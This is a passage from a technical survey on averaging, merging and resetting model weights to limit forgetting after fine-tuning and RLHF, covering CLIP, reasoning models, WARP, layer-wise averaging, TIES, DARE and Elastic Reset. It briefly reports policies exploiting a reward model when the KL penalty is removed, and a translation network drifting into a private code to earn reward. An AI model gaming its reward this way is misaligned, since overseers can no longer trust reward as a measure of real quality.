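| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered it on four of the five other test sets. Averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the initial weights kept the entire ImageNet gain and produced a model that beat both the initial and fine-tuned models on every test set. This improvement is far larger than the arithmetic for small weight changes predicts.

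Choosing the best α for each test added at most 1.1 points to these scores, and this slightly overstates the gain because the choice used the test results. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when a trainer has no information about which value will suit the task, but it isn't always best. For another image model, α = 0.8 raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 2.2 points and changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

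The averaged CLIP model can outperform both the initial and fine-tuned models because they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues examined a case where they had trained only the final layer, so averaging the weights was the same as averaging the models' scores. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, meaning its top score had a larger lead over the second, while the initial model was more confident on the shifted datasets. When the two disagreed, the average tended to follow the more confident model, which was usually the one better suited to the images.

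They also plotted trade-off curves for a smaller CLIP model, varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. Two learning rates that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet could differ by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, so accuracy on the new task alone was not enough to tell which was better. None of these settings, including the strength of an L2 penalty toward θ₀, matched the curve from varying α. Only a running average of the weights during training did.

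A more recent test is consistent with these results. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a larger model of the same type on 200 bird species. At α = 0.5, the model's score on birds from a different collection rose from 71.6 to 82.3, while its score on the training species stayed at about 91. A second training method gave a similar result. Each figure comes from one run on one model.

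### Reasoning models: one attempt and many

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used averaging to restore variety in a model's answers. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ,

Pass@k = 1 − (1−ρ)^k.

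Two models can have the same average Pass@1 but very different Pass@k. Suppose one always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first still solves 50% of the problems, and the second solves 94%. More generally, if m is the average Pass@1 and v is its variance across problems, the average Pass@k is at most

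1 − [(1−m)² + v]^(k/2).

A model can raise this limit by getting more answers right or by spreading its successes more evenly.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to maths problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The models had started giving nearly the same solution at every attempt, whether or not it was correct.

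They then averaged the latest weights equally with a checkpoint from early in the same run, usually the one after the first pass. This was an easier test than averaging with the untouched model θ₀, because the early checkpoint had already learned something about writing such solutions and was closer to the final weights. At the best ratios, the averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. With equal shares, both measures kept rising as training continued.

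The extra variety helped when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many attempts. With these methods, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also raised Pass@k, but it lowered Pass@1 and never reached the averaged model's Pass@k.

The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning with GRPO. It reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the last checkpoint or an early one chosen for its high Pass@4. Dang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which several answers are equally good. Without a KL penalty, GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, eventually put all the probability on one of them. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good answers in the proportions they had at the start.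 Reinforcement learning does not bring back variety that supervised training has removed in either case, so restoring that variety first helps.

A further test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of 114,000 long reasoning examples. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth passes again improved both measures on AIME24, a mathematics competition. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, and Pass@k's improvement there had slowed rather than reversed before averaging.

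### Animal sounds: a skill that neither endpoint had

NatureLM-audio identifies animals from recordings. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for about two million steps on pairs of sound and text. Marincione and colleagues found that the resulting model had become very rigid. It was right about 60 to 80% of the time when asked for either the common name or the scientific name of a species, but when asked for both at once, it was right 6% of the time on a set of marine mammals and 12% on a set of birds. Sometimes it gave one name and stopped, or added an unrelated remark about courtship.

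Reducing α from 1 to about 0.7 raised accuracy on the combined question to 45% for marine mammals and 63% for birds. Below 0.5, that accuracy fell sharply because the model was losing its ability to recognize animal sounds. Accuracy on the single-name questions fell steadily as α decreased. Only an intermediate model could both follow the whole instruction, as the original Llama model could, and recognize the sounds, as NatureLM-audio could.

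Marincione and colleagues also tested species from families missing from the training data, using a prompt that listed 40 possible answers. The F1 score, which here combines how many identifications are right with how many animals the model finds, rose from 0.09 to 0.28. In a simpler version with two species, NatureLM-audio seldom confused them but often gave a name that wasn't on the list. Those invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and the best α was about 0.4. The best α depended on the question, so tuning it only on the two-name prompt would have given too high a value here. The test of unseen species had only 425 recordings, and the best values appear to have been chosen on the same tests that measured the gains.

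### Merges that made the model worse

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, got worse results with three publicly available models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured forgetting by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a change and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide such losses. If a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly then gets 15 of those wrong and 15 others right, its average score stays at 60%, but this measure gives 15% forgetting.

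Some of those changes are lucky guesses that later fail. With k options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate their share as

[(1 − accuracy before)/(k−1)] · (1 − accuracy after).

In the example with four options, that is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or 5.3%, which leaves 9.7% as forgetting beyond chance.

They averaged each fine-tuned model with the one it came from. The results were:

- **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B**, which had continued pretraining on a large amount of code, got worse with even a small share of the original weights. It lost a moderate number of answers and regained few.
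- **OpenThinker3-7B**, a reasoning model, broke down. It repeated words or phrases and usually never gave a final answer. On MMLU, it lost many of the questions that OpenThinker3 had answered correctly and also many that its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had.
- **OpenThinker-7B**, an earlier model from the same project, improved slightly overall, though with moderate forgetting.

Mixing in a small share of the original weights (α close to 1) did a lot of damage to OpenThinker3, although by the arithmetic for small weight changes it should have been nearly harmless. This suggests that the loss rises steeply almost as soon as the weights move from the fine-tuned model back toward θ₀.

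Harmon and colleagues were surprised, because models with a common origin usually average well. They suspect the weights had moved further than in most earlier work on merging. They also note that they merged only two models, while others often merge eight or more, but they did not test either explanation.

### Lost tool use

Averaging Goedel-Prover-V2 with its initial model, Qwen3-32B, restored its ability to call tools but took away the skill it was trained for, which is writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check them. Its developers had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on a standard test of tool calling fell from 89.4% to 4.6% after this fine-tuning.

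They averaged the two models in steps of 10% using SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The arc and the line nearly coincide if the two sets point in almost the same direction. At each step, they gave the resulting model Lean problems and told it to use a search tool, then recorded how many problems it proved and how often at least one of its attempts included a working tool call.

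As the share of Qwen3-32B grew, the averaged models regained the ability to call tools but got worse at proofs, and no ratio kept both skills strong. Before averaging, the specialised model solved 84% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, within 32 attempts, while Qwen3-32B solved 14%. The averaged models also began to mention tools well before they could call them correctly, which fits the earlier point about skills that need many correct tokens in a row.

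The specialised model had not lost its underlying ability to call functions. Chung and colleagues trained it further on 100 examples in which a model searched a library of theorems and then wrote a proof. Its function-calling score rose to 83.8%, although the examples included no general-purpose tools and used a different format from the test. Its score on MiniF2F fell only from 84% to 82%, and its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, rose from 21.5% to 25.8% with the help of the search tool.

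The repair also made the model call tools when it shouldn't. On function-calling test requests for which none of the available tools was relevant, Qwen3-32B correctly called no tool 80% of the time, but the repaired model did so only 22% of the time. All 100 examples used a tool, so they didn't teach the model when not to use one. Still, a short training run from the specialised model reached weights with both skills, which were not on the path between that model and Qwen3-32B.

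### Training a model to have a low-loss path

Wang and colleagues examine cases where they believe no low-loss path connects the initial and fine-tuned models. One example is CoOp, which adapts CLIP by learning a prompt from a few labelled images. Across eleven datasets, CoOp raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 82.7% on the categories it trained on, but lowered it from 74.2% to 63.2% on other categories. Two established merging methods, TIES and DARE, made this trade-off worse. They suggest that the models are too far apart for merging to work.

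Their remedy, MERGETUNE, continues training from the fine-tuned weights θ to find new weights w that minimise

L(w) + λ‖w − θ₀‖² + γ · average of L(θ + t(w − θ)).

L is the loss on the new task, and λ and γ set the strength of the other two terms. The second term, an L2-SP penalty, replaces the pretraining loss because CLIP's training data aren't public. The third averages the new-task loss at several points t along the straight line from θ to w, to keep the loss low along it. The trainer then uses w itself and doesn't need to average.

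Applying this to CoOp gave 80.8% accuracy on the trained categories and 74.0% on the others. That recovers nearly all the lost accuracy but loses about two points of the gain. Most of the benefit may come from the penalty rather than the path, though. Wang and colleagues note that without the third term their method becomes KgCoOp, an older prompt-learning method that penalizes moving away from CLIP. KgCoOp alone scored almost the same, at 80.7% and 73.6%. Adding MERGETUNE to KgCoOp raised both figures by about one point.

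### What separates the successes from the failures

Averaging may work less well the further fine-tuning has moved the weights. The closest thing to a fair test of this is a comparison of two OpenThinker models, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first was trained on 114,000 examples and still performed tolerably well after averaging, while OpenThinker3 was trained on about 1.2 million and its performance collapsed. However, the datasets also differed in content, and none of these papers shows how the outcome of averaging depends on weight distance. The length of training isn't a reliable guide either. NatureLM-audio trained for two million steps and still benefited from averaging, perhaps because LoRA restricts how each weight matrix can change.

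The number of models explains less. CLIP, the small reasoning models and NatureLM-audio all improved with an average of just two.

Averaging works better if the earlier model can already do much of the new task. CLIP classified 76.6% of ImageNet images correctly before fine-tuning, and the early checkpoints of the reasoning models had already seen every training problem once. Qwen3-32B could prove little in Lean, so each increase in its share of the average removed a large part of what Goedel-Prover had learned. But averaging can still help when the earlier model is weak. On two sets of satellite and wildlife images, the initial CLIP was right less than 30% of the time, and averaging raised accuracy under changed conditions by 3.5 and 6.2 points.

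Long answers may be another reason why language models are more fragile. An image classifier makes one decision, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, each depending on those before it. Suppose averaging adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error the model can't recover from. A 200-token answer would avoid such an error 82% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of thought almost never would. This would fit the endless repetition in the merged OpenThinker3, although nobody has tested this explanation. Low loss on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that an averaged model works, and a trainer should have the model write full answers before relying on it.

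The failures also call for different responses. If a model halfway between the initial and fine-tuned models does worse than both, as the merged OpenThinker3 did on MMLU, the path between them passes through poor models, and a finer search over α is unlikely to help much. If averaging trades one skill for another, as it did for Goedel-Prover, adjusting α can set the balance between them, but a small amount of further training may give a better trade-off.

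Even a good path is limited by using one α for every layer and every prompt. The next section covers methods that give each layer its own ratio. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the correction depend on the prompt. It leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, with about 0.13% as many parameters as the model, that adjusts the model's final internal state. A gate uses the prompt to turn the adjustment on for general questions and off for the specialised task.

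In the main test in *HyperRepair*, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the initial models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on their own tasks. Leaving the adjustment on for every prompt lowered the specialised scores, which supports using a gate. The tests did not include averaging with the initial model, so they don't show how much better the gate is than a well-chosen α. *HyperRepair* trained its side networks on labelled examples from most of the same benchmarks. On some of them the repaired models outscored the initial ones, so part of the improvement was new learning, not recovery.

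## Merging several runs and treating layers differently

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its initial model using a single α shrinks every change by the same factor, both the changes that increase reward and the accidental ones that come with any training run. Averaging several independent runs reduces the accidental changes, because they differ from run to run and partly cancel. Giving each block of layers its own α makes it possible to keep most of the change in one block while undoing most of it in another.

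Wortsman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "model soup" to an average of several fine-tuned models. A year later, "rewarded soups" brought the idea to RLHF by averaging policies trained on different rewards. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) instead merges policies trained on the same reward. It combines three kinds of averaging and keeps a KL penalty throughout.

### What a second run adds

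Suppose two runs start from θ₀ and train on the same reward, ending with task vectors δ₁ and δ₂. Each gains G in reward and diverges from the initial model by D. A straight average moves the weights by (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. If reward rises steadily with movement, the average also gains G. By the approximation KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, its divergence is

D/2 + ¼ δ₁ᵀFδ₂.

The last term measures how much the two runs changed the outputs in the same way. If they made identical changes, the term equals D/2 and the average is no better than either run. If their changes are unrelated, the term is zero and the average keeps the whole gain with half the divergence. Moving a single run back toward θ₀ until its divergence halves requires α = 0.71 and keeps only 71% of the gain. With M unrelated runs, the divergence of the average falls to D/M.

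Real runs seem closer to unrelated than to identical. Ramé and colleagues trained policies from Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and changed only the order of the prompts between runs. In most of the model's 28 layers, the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees. Ramé and colleagues suspect the difference arises because in reinforcement learning each policy trains on its own responses, while supervised runs all train on the same answers. A right angle makes some cancellation in δ₁ᵀFδ₂ likely, but the term may not be zero, because F gives some directions more weight than others.

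Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run instead of separate runs, using the weights after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps. This did not improve the trade-off between reward and divergence, probably because those checkpoints share most of their accidental changes.

### One round of WARP

WARP starts from an SFT model and works in rounds:

1. Train two policies separately from the round's starting weights, each with a KL penalty toward a moving average of its own weights.
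2. Merge the two policies by spherical interpolation.
3. Move the merged model most of the way back toward the round's starting weights.
4. Start the next round from the result.

After the last round, the trainer can interpolate between the SFT model and the final merged model, choosing α to balance reward against divergence.

**The moving reference.** After every training step, the code updates the reference model by

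θ_ema ← (1−μ)θ_ema + μθ,

with μ = 0.01. This is an exponential moving average (EMA), in which each old set of weights loses 1% of its share at every step. The starting weights make up half of the average after 69 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the policy's weights moved at a constant speed, the reference would trail them by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy drifts, but it does little to limit how far it drifts over a run of 9,000 steps.

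With the SFT model as a fixed reference, reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01 (higher is better). With no penalty, the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues stopped that run and attributed most of its reward to exploiting the reward model. The moving reference, with β = 0.1, gave higher rewards than either fixed penalty and a better trade-off between reward and divergence, although the fixed reference with β = 0.01 matched it at low divergence. Halving μ or doubling β improved the trade-off slightly but slowed training.

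**Spherical interpolation.** The merged weights are

θ₀ + [sin((1−λ)Ω)/sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] δ₂,

where θ₀ is the start of the round, Ω is the angle between the two task vectors and λ is the second run's share. The code applies the formula to each layer separately, so each layer has its own Ω.

The reason to prefer spherical interpolation to a straight average is that it preserves the length of the task vectors. If both task vectors have length ℓ, their equal-weight average has length ℓ√((1 + cos Ω)/2). At Ω = 90° this is 0.71ℓ, so the merged model is closer to θ₀ than either run was. At the same angle, spherical interpolation with λ = 0.5 uses coefficients of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which lengthens the averaged task vector by 41% and restores its length to ℓ. Under the assumptions above, the lengthened version gains 1.41G for a divergence of D.

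The measurements roughly agree. Spherical merging raised reward above both runs and slightly increased divergence, while straight averaging mainly reduced divergence. Extending the straight average beyond α = 1 can recover much of the difference. When Ramé and colleagues tried this up to α = 2, the two methods did about equally well at low divergence, but spherical merging did better at high divergence. If the two runs' task vectors had the same length and the same angle in every layer, the methods would trace the same line, so any advantage must come from differences between layers.

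The spherical interpolation formula has to use task vectors. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the two policies' full weights point in almost the same direction, so spherical interpolation between them gave nearly the same result as a straight average.

For more than two runs, the code merges them one at a time. With three task vectors at right angles, the first two each get a coefficient of 0.61 and the last gets 0.5, so the order affects the result. Ramé and colleagues call the procedure suboptimal but found only small variations in performance. The trade-off curve kept improving as they merged more runs, up to the maximum of five they tried.

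**Moving back toward the start.** The last stage uses the averaging described in the previous section, with α = 0.3. It gave a better trade-off curve than stopping either training run early. When Ramé and colleagues applied it to a single run instead of a merged pair, the gain in reward was much smaller.

The measured divergence was almost proportional to α, whereas the quadratic approximation for small changes predicts α². The policies had probably moved too far for that approximation to hold. The benefit came mostly from the reward, which rose quickly at first and then more slowly as α increased, so a model with 30% of the movement kept more than 30% of the reward gain.

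The choice of α also determines where the next round begins. Starting the second round from α = 0.5 gave better results at high divergence, while α = 0.3 was better below a divergence of about 65. Ramé and colleagues compare α to a learning rate, in that smaller steps give a better result but need more rounds.

### Results and cost on Gemma 7B

The main experiment trained two policies in each of five rounds. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two, with 128 responses per step. The table gives the cumulative steps after each round and the results of side-by-side comparisons with two models from Mistral. A verdict of "slightly better" counts as 0.5, "better" as 1 and "much better" as 1.5, with negative values for the opposite verdicts.

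| Model | Total RL steps | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

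The first round produced most of the improvement and took twice as much training as a single run. The third round's model took about five times as much. The last two rounds did not improve these scores, although the reward model's scores kept rising. The two policies in a round can train in parallel on separate hardware, but the rounds must run in sequence.

The table has no unmerged run of 46,000 steps, so it can't separate the effect of merging from that of extra training. The trade-off curves are better evidence for merging, because the merged models lie above the whole training path of the runs that produced them.

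WARP's third-round model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks in the paper, by margins from 1.2 points on MMLU to 11.2 on GSM8K. This comparison doesn't measure forgetting, because Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate release, not the SFT model that WARP started from. To measure forgetting, Ramé and colleagues relied on KL from the SFT model on conversational prompts, which, like the KL penalty, can miss drift on other kinds of prompts.

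The reward is also an imperfect measure of quality, and Ramé and colleagues warn that their reward model is accurate only near the SFT model. Reward models often score long answers higher, and WARP's policies produced longer answers as they diverged. At the same divergence, the third round's answers were longer than the first's, so some of the apparent progress between rounds may come from length. Ramé and colleagues also trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length and merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged model produced shorter answers and had a better trade-off curve than a merge of two ordinary runs, perhaps because its two policies differed more.

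Google appears to have later used an improved version of WARP, alongside other techniques, in the reinforcement-learning stage described in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Eight of WARP's ten authors are core contributors to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), though that alone doesn't show that Gemma 4's training included WARP.

### A separate ratio for each block of layers

WARP uses one α for the whole model when it moves the weights back toward their starting values. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tests whether different layers need different values of α. The team fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 26 layers, on conversations to produce θ₀. They then trained θ₀ by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from the one the reward model scores highest.

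They divided the layers into an input block (layers 1 to 8), a middle block (9 to 17) and an output block (18 to 26). In each test they averaged one block with θ₀ and kept the RLHF weights in the other two. Over at least part of the range of α, averaging the input block improved both the reward and the scores on older skills such as reading comprehension. The same pattern appeared in models trained with PPO and DPO.

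#### The argument from diverse features

The paper explains this with a simplified classifier. Two models each recognise their classes from n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. For example, one model might identify a dog by its shape and the other by the texture of its coat. An averaged model can use both features, and both are less likely to fail on the same picture than one is alone. But if the two models' tasks have nothing in common, the second model's features don't help with the first task.

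Let ξ be the change in accuracy from averaging, relative to each model on its own task and averaged over the two tasks. The paper proves that

ξ(same classes) − ξ(unrelated classes) = F_p(√2(1−p)n/√(n + n₀)) − F_p((1−p)√n) ≥ 0,

where F_p is a cumulative distribution function, so it rises with its argument. If the models share no features, the first argument is 1.41 times the second. If they share half, it is 1.15 times as large, and if they share all of them, the two are equal and the advantage disappears. Averaging therefore helps most when the tasks are alike but the models solve them in different ways.

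The paper then applies this reasoning to layers. Better word representations in the lower layers can help with both translation and conversation, so the two tasks look similar there. Higher layers are more specialised, so averaging them should help less. The results of the three-block experiment are consistent with this prediction.

The theorem applies only loosely to language models, though. It covers a classifier with a single layer of features. It also assumes that the two models rely on different features, while an RLHF model starts from θ₀ and may share most of its features. WARP's independent runs, whose task vectors are nearly perpendicular, might fit the argument better.

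#### Choosing the ratios

The method that follows from this is heterogeneous model averaging (HMA). It divides the model into K blocks and sets block k to

(1−α_k)θ₀ + α_kθ.

It then looks for the ratios that maximise the average reward, subject to

(α₁ + … + α_K)/K = α,

with every ratio between 0 and 1. With three blocks and α = 0.2, the ratios could be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.2 in every block, which is ordinary averaging.

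The objective doesn't measure old skills. The method assumes that models with the same average ratio forget about equally, so the search optimizes only reward. This assumption is plausible only when the search has little freedom. With a fixed average, three blocks leave two ratios to choose, while nine leave eight, and the search can then find combinations that raise reward by weakening old skills. This happened when the team increased the number of blocks, K, from three to six and nine. Reward rose, reading comprehension fell, and the trade-off curve got slightly worse, though it stayed above the curve for a single ratio.

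Two further tests used Zephyr models, which had been trained on preference pairs with DPO. GPT-4 compared their answers with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, and the table shows how often it preferred the Zephyr model's answer. The table also reports F1 for reading, accuracy for common sense, and BLEU for French-to-English translation.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
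|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but not by much. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger of the two gains in win rate amounts to about ten prompts. GPT-4 did not judge a version with one ratio for all layers, so the table shows that averaging helps but not whether treating layers differently does. The evidence for separate ratios comes from the curves for OpenLLaMA and Zephyr-7B-β, where the reward model and an open preference model did the scoring. HMA did better than a single ratio on both.

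#### What α = 0.2 means

The team used α = 0.2 for the Zephyr-7B-β test and recommends it in general because they found that it reduced forgetting without hurting alignment. In every formula in the paper, as in this report, α is the weight given to the model after preference training, so α = 0.2 would undo 80% of DPO's changes to the weights, on average across the blocks. By the arithmetic in the previous section, the merged model should keep about 20 to 36% of the gain from DPO, yet it had a higher win rate than the full DPO model.

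This could happen if DPO had gone well past the best point, so that keeping a small part of its changes worked better than keeping all of them. The result would be easier to explain if α in the experiments were the share of the *initial* model, which would leave 80% of DPO's changes in place. Scores for the SFT model that Zephyr-7B-β started from would help decide between these readings, but the results table doesn't include them. It's worth testing both 0.2 and 0.8 when applying the recommendation.

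### Merging models trained for different tasks

Merging is harder when each run has learned something different. If one model has trained on law and another on medicine, averaging them halves the change each run made to the weights, which is called its task vector. With seven models, each task vector is scaled down to a seventh. The simplest remedy, task arithmetic, adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a scale the trainer chooses. TIES and DARE also try to stop the task vectors from interfering with one another.

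TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges task vectors in three steps. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the largest 10%, at a "density" of 0.1) and sets the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign. Suppose that, after the first step, three models change a weight by +0.05, +0.03 and −0.04. A straight average gives +0.013, because the negative change cancels half of the combined positive change. TIES leaves out the negative change because the total is positive, and averages the other two to get +0.04.

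DARE, from Yu and colleagues in the same year, randomly drops each change with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1−p). At a density of 0.1, nine changes in ten are dropped and the rest become ten times as large. The expected change to each weight stays the same, and when an output depends on thousands of weights, the random errors mostly cancel. Dropping changes is meant to leave fewer weights that two models have both changed. Trainers can then merge the models with a straight average or with TIES's treatment of signs, and *AutoMerge* (2026) tests both combinations, among other techniques.

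DARE does not reduce drift by itself. The squared length of the task vector grows by a factor of 1/(1−p) on average, or ten at this density. Under the quadratic approximation, the expected divergence is

½δᵀFδ + ½[p/(1−p)] Σᵢ Fᵢδᵢ².

The first term is the divergence without DARE, and the second is never negative. Dropping changes at random can reduce interference between models, but on average it doesn't bring a single model's outputs closer to those of the initial model.

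*Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) compared these methods by merging seven models, each trained on one task from GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tests. The separate models averaged 82.0 across the seven tasks and the pretrained model 44.5. A straight average of the weights scored 56.1, TIES 64.8 and task arithmetic 69.7. TIES beat the straight average on six of the seven tasks, but task arithmetic scored higher overall without resolving any conflicts. Much of the advantage over straight averaging may therefore come from not shrinking the task vectors. WARP uses spherical interpolation to avoid the same shrinkage.

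A wider comparison, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), found no merging technique that avoids the loss. Across all the models and techniques it examined, even the best combinations had double-digit losses on GLUE tasks, and some losses were as large as 32.8. It concludes that the limit comes from merging many tasks at once and not from any one technique.

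Merging may work better when it uses the structure of each layer. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, splits the change in each layer's weight matrix into its main directions and reduces the overlap between the directions that different tasks use. On image classifiers, this beat earlier methods by about 15 percentage points on average. The largest classifier had about 300 million parameters, and it is uncertain whether the changes in large language models have the same structure. Crisostomi also notes that no established theory predicts which models will merge well, so practitioners still find the settings by search.

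### Do TIES and DARE forget less?

These methods can also merge a single fine-tuned model with the model it came from. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods do this better than plain interpolation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of 60,000 examples, half of them legal, and merged the result with the original in varying proportions. They compared plain interpolation, TIES and DARE with a straight average at densities of 0.1 and 0.2, and DARE with TIES at 0.1.

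They measured forgetting much more broadly than most of the studies above. Their tests draw on 28 benchmarks and cover what a model can do when prompted well, how it behaves by default and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The forgetting score is the average change from the original model. To measure how much of the new learning survives, they compared the merged model's legal performance with that of the fine-tuned model before merging.

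With every method, a larger share of the fine-tuned model in the merge improved legal performance but increased forgetting. The curves differed in shape between methods, but no method kept the legal gain while preventing the forgetting. The main experiment, which used TIES on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters from three families, showed the same pattern.

TIES and DARE might offer little here because one fine-tuned model gives only one task vector, so no two changes can have opposite signs. TIES then only trims, keeping the largest changes whether or not they do any harm, and DARE has no second set of changes to keep apart. Thede and colleagues also merged the original model with two others at once, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from DPO. Conflicts are possible in that merge, but it followed the same pattern.

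When the supervised model was merged with the original and then trained with DPO, it regained some legal performance and kept part of the protection against forgetting.

For this model, a different training method might have worked better than any merge. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by 9.6% relative to the original. DPO alone, with its own data and a reference model built into its loss, raised the score by 15.4%. In a comparison of training methods under matched conditions, DPO lowered general capabilities by 2.7% on average, and supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 12.7%.

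The *CapTrack* experiments applied one merging ratio to the whole model, so they don't show whether separate ratios for each block would protect the abilities that suffered most. HMA isn't designed to protect those abilities, since its search uses only the reward. A search that also scored multilingual answers or tool use could favour ratios that protect them, but it would need tests for every ability worth keeping.

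## Resetting the model's weights during training

Averaging the weights after training can lower the reward, with no further updates to recover it. Moving the weights back toward θ₀ partway through training may also lower the reward, but later updates can recover it, ideally with less damage to other skills.

This section covers resetting the policy, which means replacing its weights with older ones to pull it back toward the initial model. Resetting the reference model, covered in the next section, has nearly the opposite effect. It puts a newer model into the KL penalty, which lets the policy drift further.

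### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of weight resetting in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. It runs on top of a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO and keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. The policy and the average both start at θ₀.

1. After each training step, update the average, θ_ema, as in WARP, so that its old value keeps a share of 1−μ.
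2. After every n steps, replace the policy's weights θ with θ_ema.
3. Set θ_ema back to θ₀ and continue training.

In WARP this average is the reference for the KL penalty. Here it becomes the policy.

If the decay rate 1−μ is 0.995 and a reset comes every 500 steps, the starting weights make up 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, of the average at the first reset. If the policy has moved in one direction at a constant speed, the average has covered about 63% of the same distance. By the earlier arithmetic for small weight changes, the policy keeps about 63% of its reward gain and 40% of its divergence after the reset. The average then starts again from θ₀, so the next reset pulls the policy back slightly further than if the average had stayed where it was.

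The reward recovers quickly after a reset because Elastic Reset never returns the policy all the way to its initial weights and doesn't reset PPO's value function. Early in a run, the value function predicts reward poorly, so the updates are noisy and some of the changes to the weights don't increase the reward. After a reset, the policy relearns with better predictions to guide its updates.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training two policies, one with a value function that kept learning and one with a frozen reward model instead of that value function. Both reached the same reward, but the policy with the frozen model drifted more. This supports the idea that a better value function reduces drift, though neither run included a reset.

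### A translation game

The paper's three main experiments all included a KL penalty. In the first, one small network translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. After ordinary training on each language pair, the two trained together on image captions in French and German, with no English captions. The French-to-English network earned reward when the German was correct, so it could increase its reward by turning the English into a private code. BLEU scores against real English translations measured this drift directly.

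The table gives averages over five runs of 50,000 updates. Replay means continued training on the original French–English pairs.

| Method | French to German, via English | French to English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before joint training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| French-to-English network frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty (β = 0.05) | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With replay | 32.2 | 35.2 |
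| With full resets to θ₀ | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| With Elastic Reset (β = 0.001) | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all the gain in German and left the English as good as at the start. The timing of the final measurement somewhat favors it, because resets came every 23,000 steps and the last one, at step 46,000, was only 4,000 steps earlier, while the policies without resets had drifted for the whole run. The trade-off curves are a fairer comparison because they use scores from throughout training, and Elastic Reset had the best curve too.

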